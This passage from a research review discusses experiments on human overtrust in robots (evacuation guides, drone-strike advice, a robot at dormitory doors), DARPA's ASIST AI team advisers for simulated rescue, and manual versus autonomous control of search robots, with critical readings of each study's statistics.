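With one robot and no crowd, the earlier mistake reduced the share of participants who followed the robot by 15 percentage points, compared with 47 in the emergency maze. A failure at a different task therefore seems to discourage fewer people from following, even on a screen. But a quarter of the online participants refused to follow a robot that had made no mistakes, whereas everyone in the real building followed a robot that had made one. Something about the physical situation must have made people more willing to follow, whether fear, obedience to the experimenters or the lack of any other guidance.

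The crowd affected whether people followed the robot more than the robot's mistake did. In a real fire, other people would usually be heading for the exits, so testing people one at a time may overestimate how many will follow a robot. Wagner cites a physical evacuation experiment by Boukas and colleagues in which the robot influenced only about 12 percent of the evacuees.

### Telling enemies from civilians

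People in the evacuation may have followed the robot to avoid smoke rather than because they trusted it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, removed this ambiguity by recording what people thought before they heard the robot's advice.

Holbrook and colleagues had participants control a simulated armed drone. At each of 12 destinations, eight grey aerial pictures of buildings appeared for 0.65 seconds each, four with a tick for "enemy" and four with a tilde for "civilian ally". One picture then came back without its symbol. Participants had to recall the symbol and state how confident they were. They then heard whether the robot agreed, and could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. Before the task, they were shown pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and most took the task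 seriously.

The robot said it could process such images but might make mistakes, when it actually did no processing. It disagreed with the participant in half of the trials, regardless of whether the participant was right. Participants did not learn the correct answers during the trials.

| | Laboratory, 135 students | Online, 423 US adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
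| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Went against their first answer when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Kept the answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

When the robot disagreed at random, it was wrong exactly as often as the person was right, so accuracy could fall below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Someone who was right 65 percent of the time and always gave way would be right in only 35 percent of the disputed cases. The loss across all trials was smaller than these figures suggest, averaging roughly 9 percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online, because the robot's agreement had almost no effect on accuracy.

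The robot's agreement did a different kind of harm by raising people's confidence about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although the robot had given them no information. In real operations, such an unfounded increase could lead someone to fire without checking further.

People were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. This suggests they were reluctant to kill on a robot's advice, but in many cases they still did.

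### Was it reasonable to give way?

Whether a participant should have changed an answer depends on how accurate they had reason to think the robot was. In the online experiment, people rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Take someone who is 55 percent sure of an answer and believes that the robot is right 80 percent of the time. If the robot disagrees, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the first answer was correct at

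(0.55 × 0.20) / (0.55 × 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.80) = 0.23

Changing the answer is then the right choice. The participants' mistake was their belief about the robot, and the experiment gave them little chance to correct it. The robot's frequent disagreement was weak grounds for suspicion, because a robot that was right 80 percent of the time would disagree with a student who was right 72 percent of the time on six or more trials in about a quarter of 12-trial sessions. The robot had also agreed with everyone in the practice trial.

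The result is therefore evidence that people place high initial trust in an unfamiliar machine, which is itself a problem, but not that they ignore a record of failure. By contrast, the cadets who followed nearly all of a scout robot's wrong advice found out after each building whether the robot had been right.

Holbrook and colleagues made the images brief and ambiguous so that people would be unsure. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had initially been 66 percent confident, on average, and those who changed it 49 percent. A drone operator who could study live video for several minutes might change their answer much less often, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for real strikes. But people are most likely to want a second opinion when the evidence is poor, so the experiment covers the cases in which a robot's advice would matter most.

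Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving people time to deliberate before the robot offers advice. This may not be enough, because their participants already had unlimited time to decide on a first answer. Another suggestion is for the robot to give advice only when asked, which would at least prevent unrequested advice from making people doubt correct answers.

People do weigh a robot's report against other evidence when they have some. In a simulated patrol ahead of a motorcade, 118 psychology students looked at 24 street scenes with varying signs of danger, such as broken windows, abandoned bags and angry passers-by. A robot then reported each scene as safe or threatening. The students trusted it most when its report matched what they could see. General attitudes to robots also predicted trust, but mainly when the robot reported emotions or intentions inferred from people's faces and behaviour,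 and less when it reported chemicals or weapons. The students only rated their trust and never had to act on a report, but the results suggest that screening people for their attitudes to robots would be of limited use if the robot only detects things like chemicals or weapons.

### What the robot looks like

In Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory, half of the students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot and half with a projection of it on a screen, which made no difference to how often they changed their answers. Online, people changed their answers in 67.9 percent of disagreements with an animated humanoid, 68.9 percent with a box-like machine that talked in the same way, and 65.1 percent with the same machine when it gave its verdicts only as text. A more human manner had a small effect, and a human shape added nothing to it.

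Findings elsewhere differ on the size and even the direction of the effect. UC Merced's *How I AI*, an account of Holbrook's laboratory, reports that people in its virtual-reality emergencies were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones. Research described in Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) suggests that users may like a more personable AI but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic. People may be more likely to follow a humanoid's advice when they need someone to lead them, but not when they need an image classified, though no single experiment has shown this. Designers cannot count on a plain appearance to prevent overtrust.

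### A robot at a dormitory door

Everyone in the experiments described so far knew they were taking part in research. At Harvard University in 2016, Booth and colleagues instead left a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two student dormitories, where it asked passers-by to let it in. A hidden operator drove it and chose its phrases. Signs at the doors warned residents not to let strangers follow them in, and less than a week earlier all students had received an email about thieves getting in this way.

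| | Let the robot through |
|---|---|
| Individuals, plain robot asking to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Groups, plain robot asking to enter | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Individuals, robot apparently delivering cookies | 16 of 21 (76%) |
| Individuals, plain robot asking to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Individuals were four times as likely to open the door when the robot carried a box of cookies and the name of an invented delivery company. As with the sign on the evacuation robot, people cooperated because the robot appeared to have a purpose, although anyone could have faked that purpose. One group asked the robot whether it had a card for the door, got no answer and let it in anyway.

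In 15 of the 72 encounters, someone mentioned the possibility of a bomb. People let the robot through in 13 of those (87 percent), compared with 51 percent of the other encounters. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger, which is plausible in a building with a security guard.

There is no good evidence that thinking of a bomb made people more helpful. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), and the interviews may have created it. The researchers report asking people who had helped the robot what concerns they had, but asking people who had refused why they refused. Asking about concerns invites a list of fears, so some of the helpers may have thought of a bomb only when asked. Still, some people opened a locked door to a robot that they could imagine was dangerous.

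This weakness is not limited to robots. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The plain robot succeeded far less often with people who were alone.

### Does this carry over to real danger?

Many volunteers probably assume a university would not let them come to harm. If so, the people in the smoke had little to lose by following the robot. Some may also have thought the experimenters wanted them to. Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) suggests that the robot may have taken on the experimenters' authority. It also raises the question of how the robot would compare with human authority figures, which the main experiment cannot answer because all 26 people had a robot guide. People in authority also give bad directions in real emergencies.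 Wagner notes that loudspeaker announcements at the World Trade Center in 2001 told people to return to their desks.

However, assumed safety cannot explain everything. The people in the online emergency maze were also in no danger, yet half of them abandoned a robot that had failed. The Harvard students did not know that they were in an experiment, although they faced an odd request rather than an emergency.

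Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, came closer to a surprise emergency. They set off a smoke alarm without warning during what seemed to be an ordinary robot experiment, with 112 people, some alone and some in groups. Over 95 percent followed the robot to a distant and less familiar exit. This is the closest study to a replication of the 2016 result, and it makes a fluke very unlikely. It confirms that people will follow a robot, but because the robot still led them to an exit, it is weaker evidence about whether they will follow one that is wrong.

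*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality test that Holbrook's laboratory designed to address the suspicion that people follow a robot only because they feel obliged to. The robot first encourages the participant to explore a virtual campus building freely and explains that any exit will work. In a second building, it makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman attacks. It then recommends hiding, and later tries to lead the participant past nearby exits to a distant one close to the gunman. In a third of the design, used for comparison, the robot shuts itself down when the shooting starts.

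According to UC Merced's account of the laboratory, over half of the participants in one study delayed evacuating because the robot told them to stay. This weakens the objection about obligation, but staying put is not always a mistake. Wagner lists shootings among the emergencies in which people should shelter in place. The walk towards the gunman is the clearer test of overtrust, and its results would be most informative when compared with those of the people whose robot had shut down.

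Real danger could make people more or less likely to follow a robot. Wagner expects people in an emergency to be tense, pliable and quick to react to a robot without considering its performance, which would make overtrust worse. Yet he and Nayyar also note that people in real emergencies rarely panic and tend to follow crowds, which would draw them away from a robot that pointed elsewhere. He says his group's attempts to confirm its simulations with physical experiments have had "mixed results", and he does not think anyone can assume that laboratory findings will hold in a real fire. Better evidence is hard to get because a staged emergency must be convincing for people's behaviour to mean much, but a convincing one may cause someone to panic and get hurt. On a campus, people also find out within days that the fire is fake.

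The effect of training is also largely unknown, because the participants were mostly students and online workers. Holbrook and colleagues call for tests with soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff. Experience alone does not always prevent misplaced trust in a machine, as the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* showed. But a trained team would have a record of how often its robot had been right and in what conditions, which the drone participants lacked. If misplaced beliefs about the robot cause most of the harm, that record may protect people more than general warnings that robots can err. The robot in Holbrook's study gave such a warning, with little apparent effect.

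Members of the public in a burning building will have no training and no record of the robot's past performance to go by. Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act as authority figures, because the hardest part of an evacuation is often getting people to leave. At the World Trade Center in 1993, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. But acting as an authority figure would also make a robot more persuasive when it gave wrong directions. Wagner's first principle is therefore that nobody should deploy an evacuation robot until its developer has shown that it will do no harm, and he rejects the argument that an untested robot is better than nothing.

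## Artificial advisers to rescue teams in a simulated disaster

Most people in the evacuation and drone experiments dealt with a robot's advice individually. A rescue crew divides up its work, so an adviser to the whole crew must also choose whom to tell and when to stay silent. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent four years on this problem in a programme called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST). Its manager, Joshua Elliott, said in ASU News' *Testing human teammates in Minecraft* (2020) that the programme would develop AI able to infer its human partners' goals and beliefs, predict their needs and step in when necessary.

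Arizona State University ran the experiments in modified versions of the video game Minecraft. In the second study, the software only had to infer the players' state and predict their actions, according to the dataset *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 2*. In the third, described by Huang, Freeman and colleagues in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3*, the software also generated advice and then issued or withheld it.

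### The rescue task

Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind*, report that 113 teams of three took part in the third study. Each team carried out two 17-minute missions in a partly collapsed building. Fifteen teams had no adviser, 14 had a human adviser, and 84 had one of six software advisers, each built by a different research group. The players, whose average age was about 23, took part from their own computers and had different roles:

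| Role | Speed | Special abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Medic | Medium | Identifies injuries and stabilises victims |
| Engineer | Slowest | Clears rubble and knows which rooms may collapse |
| Transporter | Fastest | Detects from a distance whether a room holds a victim |

Anyone could carry a victim, but a rescue counted only if the medic had stabilised the victim and the team had used the right evacuation point for the injury. When the medic treated a critically injured victim, a second player had to stay nearby or the treatment failed. A player trapped in a collapsed room had to wait for the engineer. The players talked over a video call and placed markers that also appeared on a shared map.

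The software advisers had no body in the game and communicated by text. They received data on everything the players did, marked and had in view, and the players' answers to surveys taken before the mission. They did not know where undiscovered victims were or which rooms might collapse. They were allowed to help with teamwork, such as communication and coordination, but not with the rescue work itself.

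Separate programs turned the raw data into measures that the advisers could use. Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind*, built one that estimates how much a player is trying to remember. It treats every victim whom the player has found but not yet evacuated as a memory that fades with time and grows stronger whenever the player deals with that victim. The total load is the sum of the odds of forgetting each one:

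load = Σ p/(1 − p)

Here p is the chance that the player forgets a particular victim. A victim with a 20 percent chance of being forgotten adds 0.25 to the load, one with a 50 percent chance adds 1, and one with an 80 percent chance adds 4. An adviser could remind the player when the load is high.

In teams without a software adviser, a higher load was correlated with more victims whom players found but never finished rescuing. With an adviser, the correlation largely disappeared. Lebiere and colleagues suggest that the advisers prevented errors caused by overloaded memory, but the evidence is indirect because a weaker correlation does not necessarily mean fewer errors.

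### How one adviser chose what to say

Researchers who had also worked on the scout robot built the University of Southern California's adviser, which used the same type of decision model. According to *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023), the adviser had no model of the building or the victims. It used measures such as the players' anxiety, their trust in each other and the number of unanswered requests for help to update its estimates of how well they managed stress, coordinated, kept up motivation, tracked their resources and helped each other.

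The adviser had seven interventions, each with its own trigger. It could, for example, congratulate a player for delivering a victim, point out that someone was ignoring a teammate's requests, or remind the team late in the mission to spend less time exploring. It calculated how much each available intervention was likely to improve the five qualities, and could use each one only once per mission.

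Pynadath and colleagues set the link strengths in this model by hand, using what they call "significant guesswork". They also built in the assumption that interventions improve teamwork, so that the adviser would intervene at all. An adviser built on that assumption is poorly equipped to predict when a message will do harm.

The results for individual messages were mixed. After the adviser reported that a player was ignoring requests, the problem became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions. This is weak evidence, because if the message had no effect and each mission were equally likely to go either way, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of improvement in 12 or more missions. After the adviser suggested that someone help a player who had at least five unanswered requests, the problem became less frequent in only two of 20 missions. Unanswered requests may accumulate as a mission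 goes on, so this doesn't necessarily mean the suggestion failed.

Teams with this adviser had the lowest mission scores in the study, although they did best on a measure of collective effort. Before the missions, they had also scored lower than other teams on tests of game skill, and their adviser intervened less often than any other.

### Did advised teams do better?

Overall, advice did not clearly raise scores. Pynadath and colleagues note that even human advisers brought no significant improvement over having no adviser.

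Bendell and colleagues compared strong and weak teams in the second mission. They rated players' "taskwork potential" from their sense of direction, gaming experience and performance in a Minecraft skills test. "Teamwork potential" came from a test of reading emotions in people's eyes and from questionnaires about social behaviour and working in groups. The comparison covered 53 teams that were high on both or low on both.

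Adviser type had no significant effect on these teams' scores overall (p = 0.38), but its effect depended on how strong the team was (p = 0.019 for the interaction). Weak teams scored higher with a software adviser than with none, and gained about as much as they did from a human adviser. Strong teams did not benefit from software advisers and may have done worse with them. Teams without an adviser lost more time because players were trapped in collapsed rooms (p = 0.005).

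These findings rest on very few teams without an adviser, only about seven of the 53 if the mix of advisers was the same as in the whole study. Those seven included both strong and weak teams.

In *TRIBE*, a later reanalysis, Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026) sorted transcripts of 222 missions into eight patterns according to what the players talked about. Average scores ranged from 421 points for the worst pattern to 635 for the best. Of the 28 missions without an adviser, 16 fell into the best three patterns and five into the worst three. Of the missions with the University of Southern California's adviser, nine fell into the best three and 13 into the worst three.

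Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that the unadvised teams were stronger to begin with, which would hide some of the benefit of advice. But they judged the teams by their conversations during the missions, when the advisers were already sending messages. Messages that made teams communicate worse could have produced the same result. The skill tests taken before the missions are better evidence that the University of Southern California's adviser had weaker teams.

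They also found that all six software advisers significantly changed how conversations moved between patterns, while human advisers did not. With five of the six, moves to a worse pattern slightly outnumbered moves to a better one, so the changes were not clearly improvements.

### Information and encouragement

Nearly a third of the software advisers' messages were meant to motivate. Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, compared the mix of messages each team received with its results in the second mission:

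| Type of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with score | Correlation with critical victims rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful information, such as a victim nearby | 3.2% | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Mission status, such as time left | 6.5% | 0.25 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Encouragement | 30.2% | −0.24 | −0.26 |

The helpful messages gave players information they could act on. One, addressed to a particular player, said that a nearby victim was ready to be moved and was visible on the map. Another said that five stabilised victims needed transport, in case the player was unsure what to do next. By contrast, one team received "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes, and "Great job adapting your behavior!" 11 times.

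The correlations do not prove that encouragement lowered the scores. Teams that received more messages also received more encouragement (r = 0.905), so the number of messages may have lowered the scores, rather than their content. The advisers also differed in which messages they sent most often, and some had weaker teams.

Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, partly dealt with the second problem by comparing teams that had the same adviser. For one of the advisers, teams tended to score higher when more of its interventions gave information (r = 0.54) and lower when more of them gave encouragement (r = −0.56). However, each adviser had only about 14 teams, and the researchers ran many such comparisons without correcting for chance findings.

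The teams' behaviour may also have influenced the advice they received. With one adviser, teams that received a larger share of messages about markers placed fewer markers. The messages may have discouraged players from placing them, but the adviser may equally have sent the messages because the team was already neglecting its markers. An experiment could settle such questions by having the same adviser randomly send or withhold a message whenever its trigger occurs.

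### What a message costs a team

A message to one person takes up only that person's attention, but a message to the whole team interrupts three people, even if only one can use it. The C/L rule for precautions can be adapted to show the difference. Suppose that each reader loses A seconds, that a useful message saves the team B seconds, and that p is the chance that the message is useful at that moment. Sending it to n people is worthwhile if

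p > nA/B.

If a message takes 5 seconds to read and could save 30, it is worth sending to one player when the chance that it will help is above 17 percent. For three players, the threshold is 50 percent, because they spend a total of 15 seconds reading it. An adviser that knows the transporter is free and close to a victim should therefore tell only the transporter.

Repeated messages add up in the same way. If all three players had received all 49 messages of encouragement in that mission and spent three seconds reading each, the team would have lost more than seven of its 45 minutes of combined playing time.

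A badly timed message can waste more than the time it takes to read. If a correct message about another victim draws the second player away from a critical victim, the treatment fails and the medic's time is wasted too. A message can also make a player miss what a teammate is saying. In the cordon-and-search simulation, the robot's extra messages similarly seemed to distract people from the road.

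*Socratic* (2025) describes an AI team coach whose decision rule includes a penalty for interrupting. For a flood rescue task, the coach's designers set this penalty to zero, reasoning that small delays are justified if the interruption assists the rescue. That reasoning holds for messages that help, but the coach cannot be sure in advance which ones will. Lost seconds may matter more in a rescue than in ordinary work, so the penalty should arguably be higher.

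An adviser could also interrupt less by focusing on struggling teams. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues could identify a team's eventual conversation pattern 47 percent of the time from the first tenth of a transcript, and 90 percent of the time from the first half. Always guessing the most common pattern would have been right 16 percent of the time. But the patterns accounted for only about 18.5 percent of the variation in scores, so an adviser that relied on them would still often misjudge which teams needed help.

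### The bomb disposal study

The programme's fourth study moved from rescue to bomb disposal, still in Minecraft. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) describes how teams of three searched for bombs and disposed of them by applying coloured tools in the right order. Some bombs needed three colours, but a player could carry only two. Applying the first tool started a 15-second countdown, so a teammate with the missing colour had to be close by. The players handled the bombs without a robot.

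Each team had one of two software advisers, RITA or ATLAS, which sent advice in pop-up boxes with prepared replies to choose from. The analysis covered 1,095 missions by 276 people, mostly young men. It found no clear improvement in performance over what might be expected from human-only teams. Strong teams seemed to benefit somewhat from suggestions about dividing the work, whereas in the rescue study weak teams had benefited.

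Teams with high taskwork and teamwork potential also rated the advisers highest for trustworthiness and for improving the score, and teams low on both rated them lowest. A team's actual score affected how it rated its own teamwork but had no significant effect on how it rated the adviser, so the adviser ratings are a poor guide to whether the advice worked.

In the rescue study, players with low potential for both teamwork and taskwork rated the software advisers as least reasonable, although weak teams had gained most from them. Players with high teamwork but low taskwork potential gave the highest ratings. A designer who relied on ratings alone might remove the advisers from the teams they helped most.

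The large number of missions makes the 2025 results look more certain than they are. Many people played repeatedly, one of them 131 times, but the main analysis treated each mission as a separate team. The advisers kept no record of earlier missions, so experienced players could receive the same simple advice as beginners. The pop-ups could also interrupt players who were too busy to take them in.

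The company Aptima worked on the programme with Arizona State University. In ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft*, Aptima's Adam Fouse said that the AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time had been "a bit limited", and that AI as a real-time member of a team was still in the future.

### Language models as advisers

The fourth study restricted players to prepared replies because its software could not reliably interpret free conversation. Large language models now handle such conversation easily, but they must still judge whether a team needs help and when to interrupt. Recent studies have barely tested how well they do this.

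Jalal-Kamali and colleagues asked Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, to label their eight conversation patterns. Before they gave it the scores, it labelled the worst pattern "Good Communication". They tested only this model, so the result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) used a language model to advise 13 people who each played a simple rescue game alone. Participants could press a key to get directions in a chat window and see the victims' health, which was normally hidden, for five seconds. With this help they scored more points and rescued more victims per step, but did not save significantly more victims in total. Seeing the victims' health may explain much of the gain, because the game deducted 20 points for picking up a dead victim.

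Eye tracking showed that participants looked less at the game and more at the chat when they had the model's help. The shift away from the game was less than half as large among the "experts", who had done better on tests of attention and visual search but were not trained rescuers. Oveisi and Manjunatha think the experts were checking the advice against the scene. Their experiment did not include wrong advice, so it cannot show whether this would catch errors. Participants chose when to ask for help, so the experiment avoided the problem of when the model should interrupt. In a team, one player's request need not disturb the others, but players who do not realise they have missed something will not know to ask.

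Another system helps an operator plan searches by a group of drones. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025), the full system covered 96.2 percent of the search area in an average of 463 seconds. A faster variant covered 92.3 percent in 387 seconds, but did much worse on complex and safety-critical tasks. The paper concludes that human oversight is still essential when conditions change unpredictably.

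Language models can also simulate the rescuers. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) presents a tool for simulating human teams and evaluates it with data from the ASIST programme. Such simulations could let researchers try out many advisers before recruiting people. They would help researchers study the timing of advice only if the simulated players lost time and concentration when interrupted, as real players do.

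## Rescue robots and the choice between manual and autonomous control

A search robot's team has to decide when a person should steer it and when it should steer itself. Teleoperation lets a person judge every turn, but it takes up most of that person's attention and fails if the radio link is lost. A robot that steers itself leaves its operator free for other work, but it may get stuck or overlook part of a building.

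### Sixteen search missions in Australia

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, measured what an operator adds to a group of capable robots. The robots belonged to a team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The team had tied for the top score in the 2021 final of DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest in searching tunnels and caves. The study covered 16 missions. Its comparison between operators and robots uses the 12 that took place at a test site in Brisbane and lasted 30 minutes each. The other four were hour-long cave searches that the team had recorded earlier.

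In each of these searches, three or four robots, some on tracks and some on four legs, looked for 16 objects, including ropes, helmets and a mannequin that represented a survivor. Two expert operators each searched three courses twice. The first time, they could step in whenever they liked. The second time, described as "robots alone", they could not steer the robots but still checked every picture the robots sent back, because the object detector raised many false alarms.

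| Six missions each | With an operator steering | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled by all robots | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection until the operator looked at the picture | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from looking to reporting the object | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

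The difference between two safety events and three is too small to count as evidence. Safety staff also followed every robot and could trigger an emergency stop, and one operator admitted that, because of this, they did not concentrate much on the robots' safety. In a real collapse, nobody follows the robot, and a robot that falls over may be lost.

The difference in objects found depends heavily on one pair of missions. The mission logs give these scores out of 16:

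| Course and operator | With an operator steering | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |

The right-hand column adds up to 79. The published total of 81 apparently includes two objects that came in too late to score.

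Missions with an operator steering found more objects in three pairs and tied in the other three. If steering made no difference, the same type of mission would still come out ahead in all three untied pairs a quarter of the time. Seven of the 11 extra objects came from a single pair, and on that course the robots alone found seven objects in one mission and 14 in another. Luck could therefore explain much of the gap.

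In the mission with seven objects, an obstacle left only a narrow way into part of the course. A robot got past it, but its software generated no new task on the far side, so it didn't continue. The operator, who was not allowed to help, thought driving the robot manually for a short stretch or giving it a couple of waypoints (map points to head for) would have solved the problem.

### What the operators added

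The operators rarely drove the robots, even when they were free to. Joystick driving averaged about two minutes per mission, or 7 percent of the time, although the study also gives a figure of 1.25 percent. For about 70 percent of mission time, the operators used what Robinson and colleagues call directed autonomy, in which the robots generate their own tasks, such as exploring the edge of the mapped area, and bid for them so that the best-placed robot takes each one. The operator can assign a task directly or mark a region as a priority, which changes what the robots do next. For another 12 percent of the time, the robots worked without any direction.

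The operators helped mainly by keeping the whole site in view. They noticed when the robots were exploring small corners while a whole branch of the course remained unexplored. They sent the four-legged robots into the tunnel, which suited them, and kept robots out of a playground where they were likely to fall. Sometimes they sent a second robot after the first as a backup. They used the joystick mostly for narrow gaps and when time was short, because the robots planned slowly and could not safely go at full speed.

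The operators also corrected some of the robots' reports. If a robot recognised an object but mapped it in the wrong place, the operator could fix the position, which the rules forbade when the robots worked alone. One operator credited at least one point to such a correction. Part of the operators' advantage therefore came from better reporting, and a team could keep that part without steering the robots.

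Steering made the operators slower to look at what the robots had found. This delay matters most for the mannequin, because it represented a survivor who could die waiting for help. In the six missions with an operator steering, the logs show that a robot first detected the mannequin after an average of 3 minutes 12 seconds, and the operator looked at the picture at 6 minutes 13 seconds. With the robots alone, detection took longer, at 4 minutes 7 seconds, but the operator looked slightly sooner, at 5 minutes 56 seconds. In the worst case, a robot photographed the mannequin after 43 seconds and the operator looked more than ten minutes later.

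These delays may also have occurred because the operators always did the mission with steering first, so by the second mission they had already seen the same objects on the same course. Nobody had told them to prioritize quick replies, either. A rescue team could reduce the delay by putting possible survivors at the top of the list of pictures or giving the pictures to a second person, as crews with one driver and one observer already do.

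Operators rated their mental effort and time pressure significantly higher when they could steer the robots. "As soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else," one said. Their decisions to intervene sometimes depended on how they felt. One operator partly blamed a bad mood for a stronger urge to step in, and one gave "panic" as a reason for switching to the joystick. An operator also recalled a cave run in which the crew took over because they lacked confidence in the autonomy, then rolled the robots over and damaged them.

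After watching the robots work alone, the two operators trusted them more and expected to intervene less. Both already had about 100 missions' experience with the system, so even experts learned something from watching. One suggested that new operators should start by watching the robots work without help. That would be good training if the new operators also saw a mission like the one in which the robots missed nine of the 16 objects.

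### Switching between joystick and map

The effect of switching between manual and autonomous control is hard to isolate with several robots, two operators and a changing course. Chiou and colleagues at the University of Birmingham isolated it in 2016 with one simulated robot in a maze. Their 23 participants drove the robot from one end to the other and back, once by joystick, once by clicking on destinations, and once with a button that let them switch between the two at any time. The order varied between participants.

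The researchers made each control method less effective in a different part of the maze. In one part, they added noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made the robot worse at locating itself and avoiding obstacles. In another, participants had to look at ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional shapes, and say whether the shapes were identical. The task represented an interruption, such as a commander asking for information, and participants had to give it priority over driving.

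In a well-run trial with the button, the operator clicks on a destination and the robot drives there. When the scanner becomes noisy, the operator sees the robot struggling, presses the button and steers past the trouble by joystick. When the cards appear, the operator hands control back and answers while the robot drives on. As in any human-initiative design, the operator decides when to make both switches.

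| Average | Joystick only | Map-clicking only | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 430 s | 484 s | 414 s |
| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Time plus 10 s per collision | 454 s | 490 s | 419 s |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

Letting people switch methods made them only 16 seconds faster than the joystick alone, but it removed about three quarters of the collisions. Most joystick collisions happened while people were trying to drive and answer the cards at the same time. The choice of a 10-second penalty per collision affects how the other two methods rank. With a penalty of more than about 30 seconds, map-clicking would beat the joystick. Switching ranks first at any penalty because it had both the shortest time and the fewest collisions.

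Letting the robot drive did not free participants' full attention for the cards. They took about 33 seconds to get through them when that was their only task, and 39 to 42 seconds during the missions, with no significant difference between the three control methods. Chiou and colleagues think that just having the robot waiting was distracting. Participants found being free to switch between manual and autonomous control more stressful than clicking on the map, but many preferred it because it was more fun.

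Switching well was easier in the maze than it would be in rubble. Participants had a complete map and had practised with both problems until they could finish without a collision. Each problem arose in the same part of the maze on the way out and on the way back. The two problems never occurred together, so whenever the robot or the operator was in difficulty, the other could take over. In a burning building, smoke could blind the robot's sensors and the operator's camera at the same time.

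### Robots that may take control themselves

An operator who is absorbed in something else may not think to hand over. In a mixed-initiative design, the robot can make the switch instead. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, describe one that works as follows:

1. A route planner calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal if nothing is wrong.
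2. The software compares this with the robot's actual speed. The gap between them is the error.
3. A switching rule decides whether the error calls for a change of control. The researchers had tuned it on earlier experiments, using the switches that human operators made to improve performance.
4. If so, control passes from the person to the robot or from the robot to the person. An alarm sounds, a synthetic voice announces the new mode, and a notice appears on the screen.

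The operator can still switch at any time. The alarm matters because the robot may give control to someone who is looking elsewhere. The researchers chose the sound that warns pilots when an autopilot disconnects.

The error shows that progress is poor but not why. An operator who stops to study a possible survivor produces the same error as one who is distracted, and taking control would help only the distracted operator. The design also assumes that whichever of the operator and the robot takes over can do better. The experiment again guaranteed this, because the noise and the secondary task never overlapped.

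Twenty students and university staff each searched a simulated disaster site five times, ten with the mixed-initiative robot and ten with a human-initiative one. After each trial they rated three things from 1 to 5:

| | Human-initiative, first to last trial | Mixed-initiative, first to last trial |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 4.35 to 4.55 | 4.60 to 4.90 |
| Confidence in themselves | 4.15 to 4.70 | 3.75 to 4.50 |
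| Understanding between operator and robot | 4.25 to 4.70 | 4.15 to 4.80 |

The three increases were significant only in the mixed-initiative group. Chiou and colleagues take this as a sign that trust grew because the robot played a more active part. But the increases were similar in size in both groups, and with ten people in each, chance could easily decide which increases reached significance. Averaged over all five trials, the groups did not differ significantly on any of the three ratings. The safer conclusion is that giving the robot authority to take control did not put people off. The mixed-initiative group left the robot driving itself 77 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent in the human-initiative group.

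In the mixed-initiative group, people who felt they and the robot understood each other switched control modes less often themselves and finished faster. Understanding may have prevented needless switches, or people whose trials went smoothly may have concluded that they understood the robot. The study does not compare the two groups' speed, so it doesn't show whether letting the robot switch modes improves the search.

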